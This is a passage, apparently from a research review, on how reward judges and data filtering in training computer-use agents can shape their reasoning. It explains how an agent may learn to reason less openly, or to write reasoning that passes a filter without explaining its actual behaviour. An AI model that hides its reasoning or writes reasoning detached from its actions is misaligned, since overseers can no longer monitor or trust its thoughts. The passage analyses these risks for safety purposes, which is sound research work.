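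Developers can avoid directly rewarding or penalising an agent's reasoning by hiding it from whatever assigns the score. The judge in *PRO-CUA*, for example, receives the proposed action without the thought that led to it. Training can still affect hidden reasoning indirectly. Wang and colleagues' method assigns the same advantage to everything the model writes during a run, so reasoning that precedes a penalised action also becomes less likely. An agent may therefore learn to reason less openly even if no judge reads its reasoning.

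Choosing which runs a student model imitates also affects its reasoning. A quarter of the score in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* depends on whether the agent's thoughts match its actions, and *From Patches to Trajectories* rejects rewritten steps if the record doesn't support their reasoning. This selection is less dangerous than a repeated penalty because it happens once, before training, so the student can't learn ways around it. But the student still learns to write the kind of reasoning that passed the filter, whether or not that reasoning explains its own behaviour.
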